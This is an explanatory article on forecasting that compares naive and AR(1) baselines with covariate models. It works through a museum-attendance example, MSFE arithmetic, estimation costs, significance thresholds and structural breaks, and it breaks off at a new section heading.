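# Naive and AR(1) forecasts as benchmarks, and when covariates improve on them under structural change

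## What are the naive and AR(1) forecasts, and what does it mean to beat them?

A time series is a set of measurements in date order, such as monthly inflation, a daily share price, or quarterly museum visits. The naive forecast predicts that the next value will equal the latest one. A first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), instead predicts that the series will move part of the way back towards its average. Forecasters use both as baselines because they need only the series' past values and are very easy to compute. A model that adds covariates, meaning other variables such as interest rates or the weather, is preferable on accuracy only if its forecasts are closer to the outcomes than a baseline's.

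Many forecasts fail that test. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses did not improve on the naive one. The comparison gets harder when the process behind the data changes, because a covariate can then become useful or stop being useful.

### The forecasts, worked by hand

An imaginary museum counted 15, 16, 18 and 13 thousand visitors in the four quarters of its first year, and 7, 9, 13 and 8 thousand in its second. At the end of the second year, a forecaster wants to predict the figures for the third. The forecast origin, $T$, is the last period for which the forecaster has data, and the horizon, $h$, is the number of periods from $T$ to the period being forecast.

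The naive forecast is the same at every horizon:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T$$

Here that means 8 thousand visitors in each quarter of the third year. As Nau explains in *Notes on the random walk model*, the flat line means only that later values seem equally likely to be higher or lower than the latest one, not that attendance will stand still. Forecasters also call the naive forecast the no-change or random-walk forecast. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step, and for such a series no other forecast does better on average.

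Museums have busy seasons, and the naive forecast always lags behind them. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the latest value from the same season. With $m$ seasons in a year, and for horizons of up to one year,

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m}$$

With $m = 4$ the forecasts for the third year are simply the second year over again: 7, 9, 13 and 8.

The AR(1) model needs some estimation. It has the form

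$$y_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\varepsilon_t$ is an unpredictable shock, and $\phi$ is the persistence, the share of today's deviation from the mean that the model expects to remain next period. Least squares, the usual method of fitting, chooses the $c$ and $\phi$ that make the squared errors over the past as small as possible. The eight observations give seven pairs of neighbouring quarters. The earlier members of the pairs average 13 and the later ones average 12. Multiplying each pair's deviations from those two averages and adding up the products gives 45; the squared deviations of the earlier members add up to 90. So $\phi = 45/90 = 0.5$, and $c = 12 - 0.5 \times 13 = 5.5$.

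For the first quarter of the third year the model then predicts $5.5 + 0.5 \times 8 = 9.5$ thousand. Feeding each forecast back into the equation gives the next. The mean that the equation implies is $\mu = c/(1-\phi) = 11$, and the forecasts close half of the remaining gap each quarter, which is what the general formula (for $\phi$ between $-1$ and 1) expresses:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \mu + \phi^h\,(y_T - \mu)$$

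| Forecast for year 3 (thousands) | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Seasonal naive | 7 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| AR(1) | 9.5 | 10.25 | 10.63 | 10.81 |

The naive forecast is an AR(1) with $c = 0$ and $\phi = 1$. When $\phi = 0$, the AR(1) predicts the mean whatever happened last quarter. An AR(1) forecaster has to estimate $c$ and $\phi$, which the naive forecaster fixes in advance, and seven pairs are far too few to estimate them well.

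Some forecasters avoid feeding forecasts back in by fitting a separate equation for each horizon. Agyekum and Obese (2026) do this in *Forecasting in the Fog*, which compares eight models of US inflation. They regress inflation $h$ months ahead directly on current inflation, and also call this an AR(1).

### Three kinds of covariate

The simplest covariate model adds one term to the AR(1):

$$y_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \beta\, x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

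The coefficient $\beta$ is how much the target changes when the covariate $x$ rises by one unit. To forecast quarter $T+1$ from this equation, the forecaster needs the future value $x_{T+1}$. According to *Forecasting with Exogenous Regressors*, a page in the manual for the statistical software package arch, a model with two covariates needs $2h$ such values to forecast $h$ periods ahead, or twelve for a monthly forecast six months ahead. How the forecaster obtains these values matters a good deal.

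A covariate's future values are sometimes already known. Public holidays are in the calendar, and a firm usually knows its planned prices, promotions and advertising budgets. *Causal models and predictors*, a later chapter of the same textbook, uses monthly sales and advertising for one product between 2005 and 2021. A regression on the first 188 months estimated sales as about 4,241 plus 48.77 times that month's advertising. When the regression was re-estimated every month over the final year, its forecasts missed actual sales by 1,954 on average, compared with 4,810 for exponential smoothing, which extrapolates from past sales alone and gives recent months more weight. The gain is large, but it comes from one product and one year of forecasts.

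It also depends entirely on knowing the budget. Sales had a correlation of 0.87 with advertising in the same month and 0.00 with advertising the month before, so a forecaster who knew only past advertising would have gained nothing from it.

In other applications past values do carry information about the future, and the forecaster can rely on them alone. The equation then links today's covariate to a later value of the target:

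$$y_{t+h} = c + \phi\, y_t + \beta\, x_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

The Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from unemployment, is the standard economic example. In Agyekum and Obese's version, $x_t$ is current unemployment minus its average over the previous five years. Every number on the right-hand side is available at the forecast origin, so this covariate does not itself have to be forecast.

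A covariate is harder to use when it affects the target immediately and its future values are unknown, as with the weather. The forecaster must replace the true value $x_{T+1}$ with a forecast $\hat{x}_{T+1}$, which adds an error of $\beta\,(x_{T+1} - \hat{x}_{T+1})$ to the forecast of the target. Suppose each rainy day in a quarter brings the museum 100 extra visitors. If the rain forecast is wrong by ten days, the attendance forecast will be off by 1,000, even if the model is otherwise perfect. *Forecasting with regression*, a chapter from another textbook, warns that predicting the covariates can be harder than predicting the target without them.

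The same chapter distinguishes ex-ante forecasts, which use only information available when the forecast was made, from ex-post forecasts, which use the covariate's actual later values. Ex-post forecasts help diagnose a model by showing how much of the error came from predicting the covariate, but they don't show that anyone could have beaten the baseline at the time. For example, a test of an ice-cream forecast that uses next week's actual temperatures relies on information the forecaster would not have had.

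Both known future covariates and past-only covariates are common in practice. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 forecasting tasks, built from public data to test pretrained forecasting models. Of these tasks, 30 include known future covariates and 24 include past-only covariates, with some including both.

To improve a forecast, a covariate has to add information that the target's own past does not already contain. Ice-cream sales and temperature both peak in summer, so they correlate even if temperature adds nothing to a forecast that already allows for the season. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a covariate will help. Comparing forecast errors with and without the covariate gives better evidence.

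### Measuring a win

Suppose the museum's third year brings 10, 12, 16 and 10 thousand visitors. In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster moves the origin forward as each quarter's figure arrives and forecasts the next quarter. Suppose also that a rival model, which uses the planned exhibition programme as a covariate, gave the forecasts in the fourth row below. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast.

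| Thousands of visitors | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 10 | 12 | 16 | 10 |
| Naive forecast | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Naive error | 2 | 2 | 4 | −6 |
| Covariate forecast | 7 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Covariate error | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Bias is the average error. It is 0.5 for the naive forecast and 3 for the covariate model, which came in too low every quarter. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the average of the squared errors: $60/4 = 15$ for the naive forecast and $38/4 = 9.5$ for the covariate model. The two measures are related, as Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, set out:

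$$\text{MSFE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, is $0.25 + 14.75 = 15$ for the naive forecast and $9 + 0.5 = 9.5$ for the covariate model. The covariate model is badly biased but has the lower error because its errors hardly vary.

The naive forecast has a small bias because its errors largely cancel. Each one-step-ahead error is the change in the series from one period to the next, so the intermediate values drop out of the sum: $(10-8)+(12-10)+(16-12)+(10-16) = 10-8$. Over $P$ forecasts, the bias is therefore the last outcome minus the value at the first origin, divided by $P$. If the series keeps returning to a fixed mean, that difference stays moderate while $P$ grows. *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias* shows that the variance of the bias shrinks in proportion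 to $1/P^2$ for random-walk forecasts, but generally only in proportion to $1/P$ for forecasts from the correct model. Low bias alone is a poor reason to prefer the naive forecast, because its errors may still be large in both directions.

Relative MSFE is the model's MSFE divided by the baseline's, here $9.5/15 = 0.63$. A value below 1 means the model beats the baseline. The skill score expresses the same ratio as a percentage improvement, $100 \times (1 - 0.63)$, or about 37%. The percentage depends on the measure, so a claim of "37% better" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. In this example, the improvement is only 20% if we first take the square root of each MSFE, which converts squared visitors back to visitors, and 14% if we compare average absolute errors (3 against 3.5).

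Whether a model beats the naive forecast can also depend on the horizon. Agyekum and Obese tested their Phillips curve on roughly two hundred monthly forecast origins from 2007 onwards, using the data as they stood at the time. Three months ahead, it did worse than the naive forecast, with a relative MSFE of 1.075 (a skill score of −7.5%). It beat the naive forecast twelve months ahead, with a ratio of 0.82 (a skill score of 18%).

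A strict test uses only the data available at the forecast origin, because statistical offices later revise their figures. The US growth estimate for the first quarter of 2022, for example, went from −1.4% to −1.5% and then −1.6% within a few months. A test that uses the final figure gives the model information that no forecaster had at the time.

To summarize a model's accuracy across many series in one number, Shchur and colleagues divide its error on each task by that of the seasonal naive forecast and take the geometric mean of these ratios. A model that halves the error on one task and doubles it on another has a geometric mean of 1, which corresponds to a score of zero. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which would make the model look worse than the baseline.

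### What can change in a series

This arithmetic describes the past, and whether a win continues depends on how the series behaves over time. A stationary series has a constant mean and variance, so any stretch of it looks much like any other. Castle and Hendry (2019), in *Modelling our Changing World*, regard such series as the exception in economic, social and environmental data. Hendry and Pretis, in *All Change!*, give a non-stationary example, the average age at death in London, which was about 45 in the 1860s and is now close to 80. Series can be non-stationary for different reasons, and the differences matter for forecasting.

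One reason is a unit root, which means that shocks accumulate and never fade. Think of a jar of loose change into which a household drops coins, and from which it takes them, in haphazard amounts. Today's total is yesterday's total plus whatever went in or out:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

This is the random walk again. The total has no mean to return to, and its variance around the starting value grows with every step, but the rule that generates it never changes. A series can therefore be non-stationary while all its parameters stay constant. Unit roots also make covariates look better than they are. Castle and Hendry note that when two unrelated series both accumulate shocks, a standard test that should find a significant correlation 5% of the time finds one about 70% of the time.

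A structural break, by contrast, is a lasting change in the parameters. A location shift is a break that changes $\mu$ in the AR(1) equation, the mean around which the series moves. For example, the British birth rate fell sharply after the contraceptive pill arrived, and a forecaster who expected it to return to its old average would have forecast too high a rate year after year.

A break can also alter $\beta$, the link between covariate and target. When a town's households replace their gas boilers with electric heat pumps, a cold day raises electricity demand more than it used to, though the weather has not changed. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) cites work by Pesaran and Timmermann in which oil prices were an important predictor of stock prices during the 1970s but later stopped being one.

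A change in $\beta$ often causes a location shift. Suppose daily electricity demand in the town is 100 units plus $\beta$ for each degree of cold below some threshold, and the average day is 8 degrees below it. If $\beta$ rises from 2 to 5, average demand rises from 116 to 140. The mean stays the same only if the covariate averages zero. Clements and Hendry make the corresponding point about $\phi$, that a shift in the persistence of a zero-mean series does not bias the forecasts, although it can affect their variance.

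They add that whether a break occurs depends on the forecasting model as well as on the process being forecast. When the process changes, a model with fixed parameters breaks unless it already contains the right term for the change, in which case its parameters stay constant. If the museum closes a wing and attendance drops for good, an AR(1) has a location shift. A model with floor space among its covariates may need no change in its parameters, because the fall in floor space accounts for the drop.

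## Why are these two forecasts the standard baselines, and which is harder to beat?

Both baselines are easy to compute, and each has the lowest possible MSFE for one simple kind of series: the naive forecast for a random walk, and the AR(1) forecast, if the forecaster knows $c$ and $\phi$, for a series that closes the same fraction of the gap to a fixed mean each period. They therefore set a minimum standard for more elaborate methods. Cooper (1972) wrote in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* that forecasters should discard any method that cannot do better than a purely mechanical one.

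### The contests of the 1970s

Statisticians had worked with autoregressions since the 1920s. But as Diebold (1997) recounts in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, economists in the 1950s and 1960s put their effort into large Keynesian models. These were systems of equations, one for consumption, another for investment and so on, and economic theory supplied their form.

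Cooper refitted seven such models of the US economy to data from 1949 to 1960 and then forecast the next twenty quarters, one quarter ahead. Cooper compared them with an autoregression that used up to eight past quarters of the target. The forecasts were ex-post, so the large models used the actual values of their exogenous variables. Even so, the autoregression was the most accurate for more than half of the 33 variables and groups of variables in Cooper's summary, although for many of them it was compared with several large models at once. It did especially well on price indices, interest rates, wages and employment. The large models did better on real output, business investment and inventories.

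Stephen Goldfeld, who had built one of the seven models, objected in a published comment that forecasts one quarter ahead favour autoregressions. For real output between 1955 and 1966, the average absolute error of a two-lag autoregression grew from \$3.6 billion at one quarter to \$14.4 billion at six, while that of one of the large models grew only from \$2.4 billion to \$5.8 billion. His objection is fair for output, but he gave no such figures for prices and interest rates, where the autoregressions had done best.

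Two further papers tested forecasts that used only information available at the time. *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson, 1972) examined a large model named after the Federal Reserve and two universities. *The Ex Ante Prediction Performance…* (J. Phillip Cooper and Nelson, 1975) added a second, the St. Louis model. (This is a different Cooper.) In an interview in *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice* (Ericsson, 2016), David Hendry recalls that models of a single series could beat the large systems. He at first blamed the large models' poor treatment of how effects unfold over time. He later saw that Nelson's models also had an advantage because they forecast changes rather than levels, which helps when the mean of a series shifts.

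Elaborate univariate models, which use only the target's own past, did not displace the simple ones. In *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, Armstrong (1984) reviewed 25 years of research and concluded that sophisticated extrapolation had barely improved accuracy.

### The two errors compared

Which of the two baselines is harder to beat depends on persistence, the horizon and the amount of data. Suppose the target is a stationary AR(1) with mean $\mu$, variance $v$ and $\phi$ between 0 and 1. A share $\phi$ of any deviation from the mean survives each period, so values $h$ periods apart have a correlation of $\phi^h$. The naive error is the difference between two such values, and its mean square is

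$$\text{MSFE}_{\text{naive}} = v + v - 2\phi^h v = 2v\,(1-\phi^h)$$

The AR(1) forecaster who knows the parameters predicts that $\phi^h(y_T-\mu)$ of the current deviation will remain. The variance of that predictable part is $\phi^{2h}v$. The error accounts for the rest of $v$, as Hendry (2008) also derives in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*:

$$\text{MSFE}_{\text{AR(1)}} = v\,(1-\phi^{2h})$$

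Since $1-\phi^{2h} = (1-\phi^h)(1+\phi^h)$, most of this cancels when we divide one by the other:

$$\frac{\text{MSFE}_{\text{AR(1)}}}{\text{MSFE}_{\text{naive}}} = \frac{1+\phi^h}{2}$$

With $v = 100$, the formulas give these values:

| Persistence $\phi$ | Horizon $h$ | Naive MSFE | AR(1) MSFE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 20 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 143.5 | 92.0 | 0.64 |

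The naive forecaster treats today's deviation from the mean as permanent. When $\phi = 0.9$, this is nearly right one period ahead, because only a tenth of the deviation will fade, and the AR(1) forecast's MSFE is just 5% lower than the naive forecast's. Twelve periods ahead, about 72% of the deviation will have faded, and the AR(1) forecast's MSFE is 36% lower. The naive forecast is worse than always predicting the mean, which has an MSFE of $v$ at any horizon, whenever $\phi^h$ is below one half. With $\phi = 0.9$, this happens from the seventh period on.

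### What estimation costs

On this arithmetic the AR(1) always wins, but real forecasters do not know $c$ and $\phi$. Hendry shows that estimating $k$ coefficients of a regression from $T$ observations raises the one-step error variance by a factor of about $1 + k/T$, so long as the predictors keep behaving as they did in the sample. The AR(1) has two coefficients. Its shocks have variance $\sigma^2 = v(1-\phi^2)$, which is also its one-step MSFE when the parameters are known, and so with estimated parameters

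$$\text{MSFE}_{\text{AR(1)}} \approx \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{2}{T}\right)$$

In the same units the naive forecast's one-step MSFE is $2\sigma^2/(1+\phi)$. The naive forecast therefore wins when

$$\frac{2}{1+\phi} < 1+\frac{2}{T}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \phi > \frac{T-2}{T+2}$$

The threshold is 0.82 with 20 observations, 0.92 with 50 and 0.98 with 200, so a long record favours the AR(1) unless the series is very close to a random walk.

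The choice between the two makes little difference one step ahead. If $\phi$ is 0.95 and $T$ is 50, the naive MSFE is about $1.026\sigma^2$ and the AR(1)'s is about $1.04\sigma^2$, a difference of just over 1%. At longer horizons, both the AR(1)'s advantage and its estimation error are larger. With $\phi = 0.9$ and $h = 12$ again, and 50 observations, the same kind of approximation adds about 5 to the AR(1)'s MSFE for error in $\phi$ and about 20 for error in the mean. This raises the total from 92 to roughly 117, still well below the naive forecast's 143.5.

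An AR(1) forecast with an estimated $\phi$ can do worse than predicting the mean. Hendry shows that when the forecaster knows the series' mean, using the estimate gives a better forecast only if its t-ratio, the coefficient divided by its standard error, exceeds roughly the horizon $h$. With $\phi = 0.5$ and $T = 50$ the t-ratio is about 4, so the mean does better from five steps ahead. But the gain at five steps is about 0.05% of the variance, and Hendry generally considers estimation error much less important than structural breaks.

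### Close to a random walk

The threshold formula is least reliable when $\phi$ is near 1, which is when forecasters most need it. The approximation assumes that the sample covers many swings around the mean. At $\phi = 0.95$, about half of a deviation remains after 13 periods, so 50 observations may contain only a few swings and provide little information about the mean.

Least squares also tends to underestimate $\phi$ in small samples. Marcet and Jarocinski (2020) trace this finding to Quenouille in 1949 and Hurwicz in 1950, and *Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model and Its Impact on Predictions* (2009) notes that the bias is especially large for series close to a random walk. One cause is that the forecaster estimates the mean from the same data. If the series drifts upwards during the sample, the sample mean rises too, so the series appears to have stayed closer to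 its mean than it really did. For a model with a constant, a standard approximation of the average bias is $-(1+3\phi)/T$. If the true $\phi$ is 0.9 and $T$ is 50, the average estimate is about 0.83. A model with that estimate implies that half of a deviation from the mean disappears in under four periods, instead of the true six to seven.

Researchers disagree about whether to correct for this. Marcet and Jarocinski explain that a frequentist, who judges a method by how it performs over repeated samples, adjusts an estimate close to 1 upwards. A Bayesian who starts by treating all values of $\phi$ as equally plausible sees no need to, because the uncorrected estimate is already at the centre of the values the data support. An estimate of $\phi$ that is too low raises the MSFE, but it need not bias the forecasts on average. The forecasts are too low when the series is above its mean and too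 high when it is below, and in Hendry's symmetric example these errors cancel.

Hansen (2010), in *Averaging Estimators for Autoregressions with a Near Unit Root*, replaces the simple approximation with a theory designed for $\phi$ near 1. In large samples, the error depends on $\phi$ and $T$ only through $T(1-\phi)$, the distance of $\phi$ from 1 scaled by the sample size. The rough threshold above corresponds to $T(1-\phi)$ of about 4. Turner (2004), in *Local to unity, long-horizon forecasting thresholds for model selection in the AR(1)*, uses the same framework to find where the estimated AR(1) and the random walk have equal expected squared error. These points change with the forecast horizon.

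A forecaster cannot observe $T(1-\phi)$, so the choice between the two forecasts has to be made some other way. According to Bec and Nielsen, Box and Jenkins, whose 1970 textbook made univariate models popular, advised modelling the changes in a series when $\phi$ is close to 1 and its level otherwise. Many forecasters choose by first testing for a unit root. *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models for Forecasting Macroeconomic Time Series* supports this practice. Across 215 monthly US series and 49 univariate methods, autoregressions with such a test had the best overall record of any single method. Hansen's calculations nevertheless give strong reasons to use a weighted average of the two forecasts instead of testing first.

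The 215-series comparison also found that combining forecasts improved on its best single method, which helps reconcile the two findings. Averaging the naive and AR(1) forecasts also counteracts the downward bias. For the museum in the earlier example, the naive forecast was 8 thousand visitors and the AR(1) forecast was 9.5 thousand. Their simple average is 8.75 thousand, the same forecast an AR(1) with the same mean would give if its persistence were 0.75 rather than the estimated 0.5.

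At very long horizons, whether a series is stationary matters more than the sample size. Lunsford and West (2024) used annual data on ten economic variables from many countries to check whether forecasting models gave realistic ranges of outcomes. At horizons of 10 and 25 years, the AR(1) did reasonably well for variables that were plausibly stationary, and the random walk did reasonably well for those that were plausibly nonstationary. No model did well at 50 years.

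### When another baseline is the fair one

Some series need a different baseline because their past has an obvious feature, such as seasonality, that neither of these two forecasts captures. In the third year, the museum's exhibition model had a relative MSFE of 0.63 against the naive forecast, an apparent improvement of 37%. The seasonal naive forecasts for that year, which repeat the previous year's figures, were 7, 9, 13 and 8 thousand, against outcomes of 10, 12, 16 and 10 thousand. Their errors were 3, 3, 3 and 2, so their MSFE was $31/4 = 7.75$. Against this baseline, the exhibition model's relative MSFE was $9.5/7.75 = 1.23$, or 23% worse. Most of its apparent gain over the naive forecast therefore came from knowing the season rather than the exhibition programme.

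Stock returns need another baseline. If a share price is close to a random walk, the naive forecast is sensible for the price but poor for the return, the percentage change in the price. Returns then have a persistence of about zero, so predicting that the last return will repeat has an MSFE of $2v$, twice that of predicting the historical mean. A regression with a worthless covariate whose estimated effect was zero would predict the mean, and so would have half the MSFE of the naive forecast. Researchers on returns therefore usually compare their models with the historical mean, which is hard to beat.

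Inflation lies between these cases because it combines a slow-moving trend with quarterly noise. Suppose the trend is constant for a while and the noise has variance $s^2$. Using the latest quarter's inflation as the forecast for the next quarter gives an MSFE of $2s^2$, with $s^2$ from the noise in each quarter. Averaging the last four quarters cuts the noise variance in the forecast to $s^2/4$ and the MSFE to $1.25s^2$. But the average responds more slowly when the trend moves. In 2001, Atkeson and Ohanian used this average to predict inflation over the following four quarters and found that standard Phillips curve models could not improve on it, as Stock and Watson (2008) describe in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*.

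Stock and Watson also use a stronger univariate model, which splits inflation into a random-walk trend and temporary noise and lets the variance of each change over time. Its forecast follows recent inflation closely when the trend has been moving a lot and averages over a longer period when noise dominates. They compare Phillips curve models with a benchmark of this quality and find that the models forecast better in some periods and worse in others. A simpler candidate is the ARMA(1,1), which adds a term for the latest shock to an AR(1). Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017) found that it predicted changes in inflation better than models with large sets of covariates.

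Within the sample used to fit it, an autoregression is at least as stringent a test as the naive forecast, because it includes the naive forecast as a special case and can use better weights. Cooper argued for this reason that it is always at least as stringent, but outside that sample the estimated weights can be worse than the naive forecast's fixed ones, as the threshold formula shows. Neither baseline can therefore replace the other.

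A covariate model's score against the naive forecast also mixes two gains, one from reversion to the mean and one from the covariate. If the target is a stationary AR(1), then with known parameters

$$\frac{\text{MSFE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSFE}_{\text{naive}}} = \frac{\text{MSFE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSFE}_{\text{AR(1)}}} \times \frac{1+\phi^h}{2}$$

For a monthly series with $\phi = 0.9$, the AR(1)'s MSFE twelve months ahead is about 0.64 times the naive forecast's. If adding covariates to a model with lagged values of the target raises its MSFE to 10% above the AR(1)'s, its MSFE relative to the naive forecast is still $1.10 \times 0.64$, or about 0.71. A researcher who reported only that figure could claim a 29% improvement and credit it to the covariates, even though they made the forecasts worse.

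## When does a covariate reduce forecast error if the relationships stay constant?

A covariate lowers the MSFE when the information it adds reduces the error by more than estimating its coefficient increases it. If all parameters stay constant, any covariate with a real effect lowers the MSFE given enough data. Forecasters often have too little data, and several common features of covariates reduce the gain further.

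### The trade-off for one covariate

Suppose the target depends on a constant and one covariate whose value the forecaster will have in time:

$$y_t = c + \beta x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The shocks have variance $\sigma^2$ and the sample has $T$ observations. Leaving $x$ out turns its effect into extra noise, which adds $\beta^2\,\text{var}(x)$ to the MSFE. Including it means estimating $\beta$, and the estimate has a sampling variance of about $\sigma^2/(T\,\text{var}(x))$. In the forecast, this error multiplies the covariate's deviation from its mean, so it adds about $\sigma^2/T$ to the MSFE. Including the covariate therefore pays when

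$$\psi^2 = \frac{T\,\beta^2\,\text{var}(x)}{\sigma^2} > 1$$

The noncentrality $\psi$ is the true coefficient divided by its standard error, so a covariate is worth including if its true coefficient is larger than its standard error. In *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018) derive the rule for a model that already contains another covariate. The threshold for $\psi^2$ is then $T/(T+2)$, or 0.98 with 100 observations.

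With $T = 100$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\text{var}(x) = 1$, estimation costs 0.01, so $\beta$ must exceed 0.1:

| True $\beta$ | Cost of leaving $x$ out | Cost of estimating $\beta$ | Effect of including $x$ on the MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | +0.0075 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | −0.24 |

To break even, a covariate must explain about $1/T$ of the target's variance, or about 1% with $T = 100$ observations. Halving the coefficient quadruples the number of observations needed. A covariate with $\beta = 0.05$ needs 400 observations, or 100 years of quarterly data.

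### Why the usual 5% test is too strict

The true $\beta$ is unknown, so the decision has to be based on the t-ratio, which uses the estimate. The expected squared t-ratio is roughly $1 + \psi^2$, where the 1 comes from sampling error. At the break-even point $\psi^2 = 1$, this equals about 2, which corresponds to a t-ratio of about 1.41. The t-ratio of an irrelevant covariate exceeds 1.41 in absolute value about 16% of the time, so using this cutoff amounts to testing at the 16% significance level. The usual 5% test requires a t-ratio of 1.96.

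A 5% test discards useful covariates more often than a 16% test does. When $\beta$ is 0.2 in the example, $\psi$ is 2, and the 5% test drops the covariate about half the time, compared with 28% for the 16% test. With 100 observations, including a covariate that does nothing raises MSFE by only about 1%, so a forecaster can accept weaker evidence than a scientist may want before announcing an effect.

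Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a widely used score for choosing between models, leads to the same cut-off. The score is $2k - 2\ell$, where $k$ is the number of parameters and $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, a measure of fit. Lower scores are better. One more covariate raises $2k$ by 2, so the score improves only if $2\ell$ rises by more than 2, and in large samples that rise is approximately the squared t-ratio. Sutherland, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion*, put the cut-off at a p-value of 0.157. (The p-value is the probability of a t-ratio at least this large if the covariate had no effect.)

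One of their simulations, with 200 observations and six covariates, four of which have real effects, shows both the benefit and the risk. One covariate had a true coefficient of 0.25, about twice its standard error, but a p-value of 0.067. AIC kept it, but a 5% test would have dropped it. AIC also kept a covariate that a forecaster who knew the true coefficients would have left out. Its true coefficient was −0.1, smaller in magnitude than its standard error of about 0.12, but AIC kept it because the estimate happened to be −0.17.

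The choice of significance level usually makes little difference. In an example with 50 observations, Castle, Doornik and Hendry compare testing a covariate with always including it. A 5% test raises the MSFE by up to about 3%, and a 16% test by up to about 1.6%. If the covariate is irrelevant, either test lowers the MSFE by just under 2%.

### Overlap with the target's own past

Most models that a forecaster would compare with an AR(1) also contain the lagged target. If the covariate has a correlation of $\rho$ with it, only a share $1-\rho^2$ of the covariate's variance is new information, and the noncentrality falls accordingly:

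$$\psi^2 = \frac{T\,\beta^2\,\text{var}(x)\,(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the museum's forecaster considers adding last quarter's hotel bookings in the city. Tourists fill both the hotels and the museum, so bookings have a correlation of 0.9 with last quarter's attendance. Only 19% of the variance in bookings is not explained by that attendance. In the example with 100 observations, the coefficient on bookings must therefore exceed 0.23, instead of 0.1, to reduce forecast error.

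Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, proposed a search method that allows for this. The forecaster first models each series from its own past, then looks for relationships between the residuals.

### The cost of forecasting the covariate

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster has the value of $x$ that enters the equation. If the covariate acts immediately and its future is unknown, part of the gain disappears. Suppose $x$ is an AR(1) with persistence $r$, so that only a share $r^2$ of its variance is predictable one step ahead. Before estimation costs, including the covariate then lowers the MSFE by

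$$\beta^2\,r^2\,\text{var}(x)$$

The remaining $\beta^2(1-r^2)\,\text{var}(x)$ stays in the forecast error variance, as it would if the forecaster left the covariate out. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\text{var}(x) = 1$, knowing the future covariate reduces the error variance by 0.25. Forecasting the covariate one step ahead reduces it by 0.20 if $r = 0.9$, by 0.06 if $r = 0.5$, and not at all if $r = 0$. At horizon $h$, forecasting the covariate achieves a share $r^{2h}$ of the full reduction, which for $r = 0.9$ is only 8% twelve periods ahead.

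Using the naive forecast for the covariate is worse than leaving the covariate out when $r$ is below one half, because the naive error then varies more than the covariate itself. In one of Castle and colleagues' simulations, the covariates had a persistence of 0.5 and no parameter changed. The correct equation had an MSFE of 1.13 when it used the covariates' actual future values and 1.59 when it used their past averages instead.

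A more persistent covariate is easier to forecast, but its effect on the target is also easier to predict from the target's own past. Suppose $\beta = 2$, $r = 0.9$, and both $\sigma^2$ and $\text{var}(x)$ are 1. The target's variance is $4 + 1 = 5$. A model that forecasts the covariate explains $4 \times 0.81 = 3.24$ of it, for an MSFE of 1.76. The target's correlation with its own previous value is $4 \times 0.9/5 = 0.72$, so an AR(1) without the covariate explains $0.72^2 \times 5 = 2.59$, for an MSFE of 2.41. The covariate model's MSFE is 65% lower than that of predicting the mean but only 27% lower than the AR(1)'s. A univariate model with more lags would narrow the gap.

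### Many weak covariates

Estimation error adds up across covariates, even when each contributes little. Twenty uncorrelated covariates, each with $\beta = 0.05$, together account for $20 \times 0.0025 = 0.05$ of the target's variance, but estimating their coefficients from the same 100 observations adds about 0.20 to the MSFE. Including them all therefore raises the MSFE from 1.05 to about 1.20, although each has a real effect. The actual increase is larger, because the approximation understates estimation error when the number of covariates is a sizeable fraction of $T$.

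Shrinkage offers a middle course between including and excluding. The forecaster multiplies each estimated coefficient by a factor $w$ between 0 and 1, so that the cost per covariate, compared with knowing $\beta$, becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left[(1-w)^2\psi^2 + w^2\right]$$

Setting $w = 0$ leaves the covariate out and $w = 1$ includes it in full. The MSFE is lowest at $w = \psi^2/(1+\psi^2)$. For the 20 weak covariates, $\psi^2$ is 0.25 and the best $w$ is 0.2, which gives an MSFE of 1.04, 1% lower than with no covariates. Any $w$ above 0.4 gives a higher MSFE than leaving them out.

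*Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to monthly US stock returns. It estimates the minimum shrinkage needed for a model with 14 macroeconomic indicators and last month's return to have a lower expected error than a forecast of zero. Macroeconomic indicators have typically explained less than 5% of the variation in monthly returns. Estimating 15 coefficients from 20 years of monthly data adds forecast error equal to about $15/240$, or 6%, of the variance, so without shrinkage the whole gain would disappear.

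Even a careful method may not recover all the predictability that exists. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), the models for stock returns and several other financial series fell far short of a theoretical lower bound on predictability. The paper suggests that the models may have had the wrong form, or that sampling variation may put a hard limit on accuracy.

### Unrelated series that seem related

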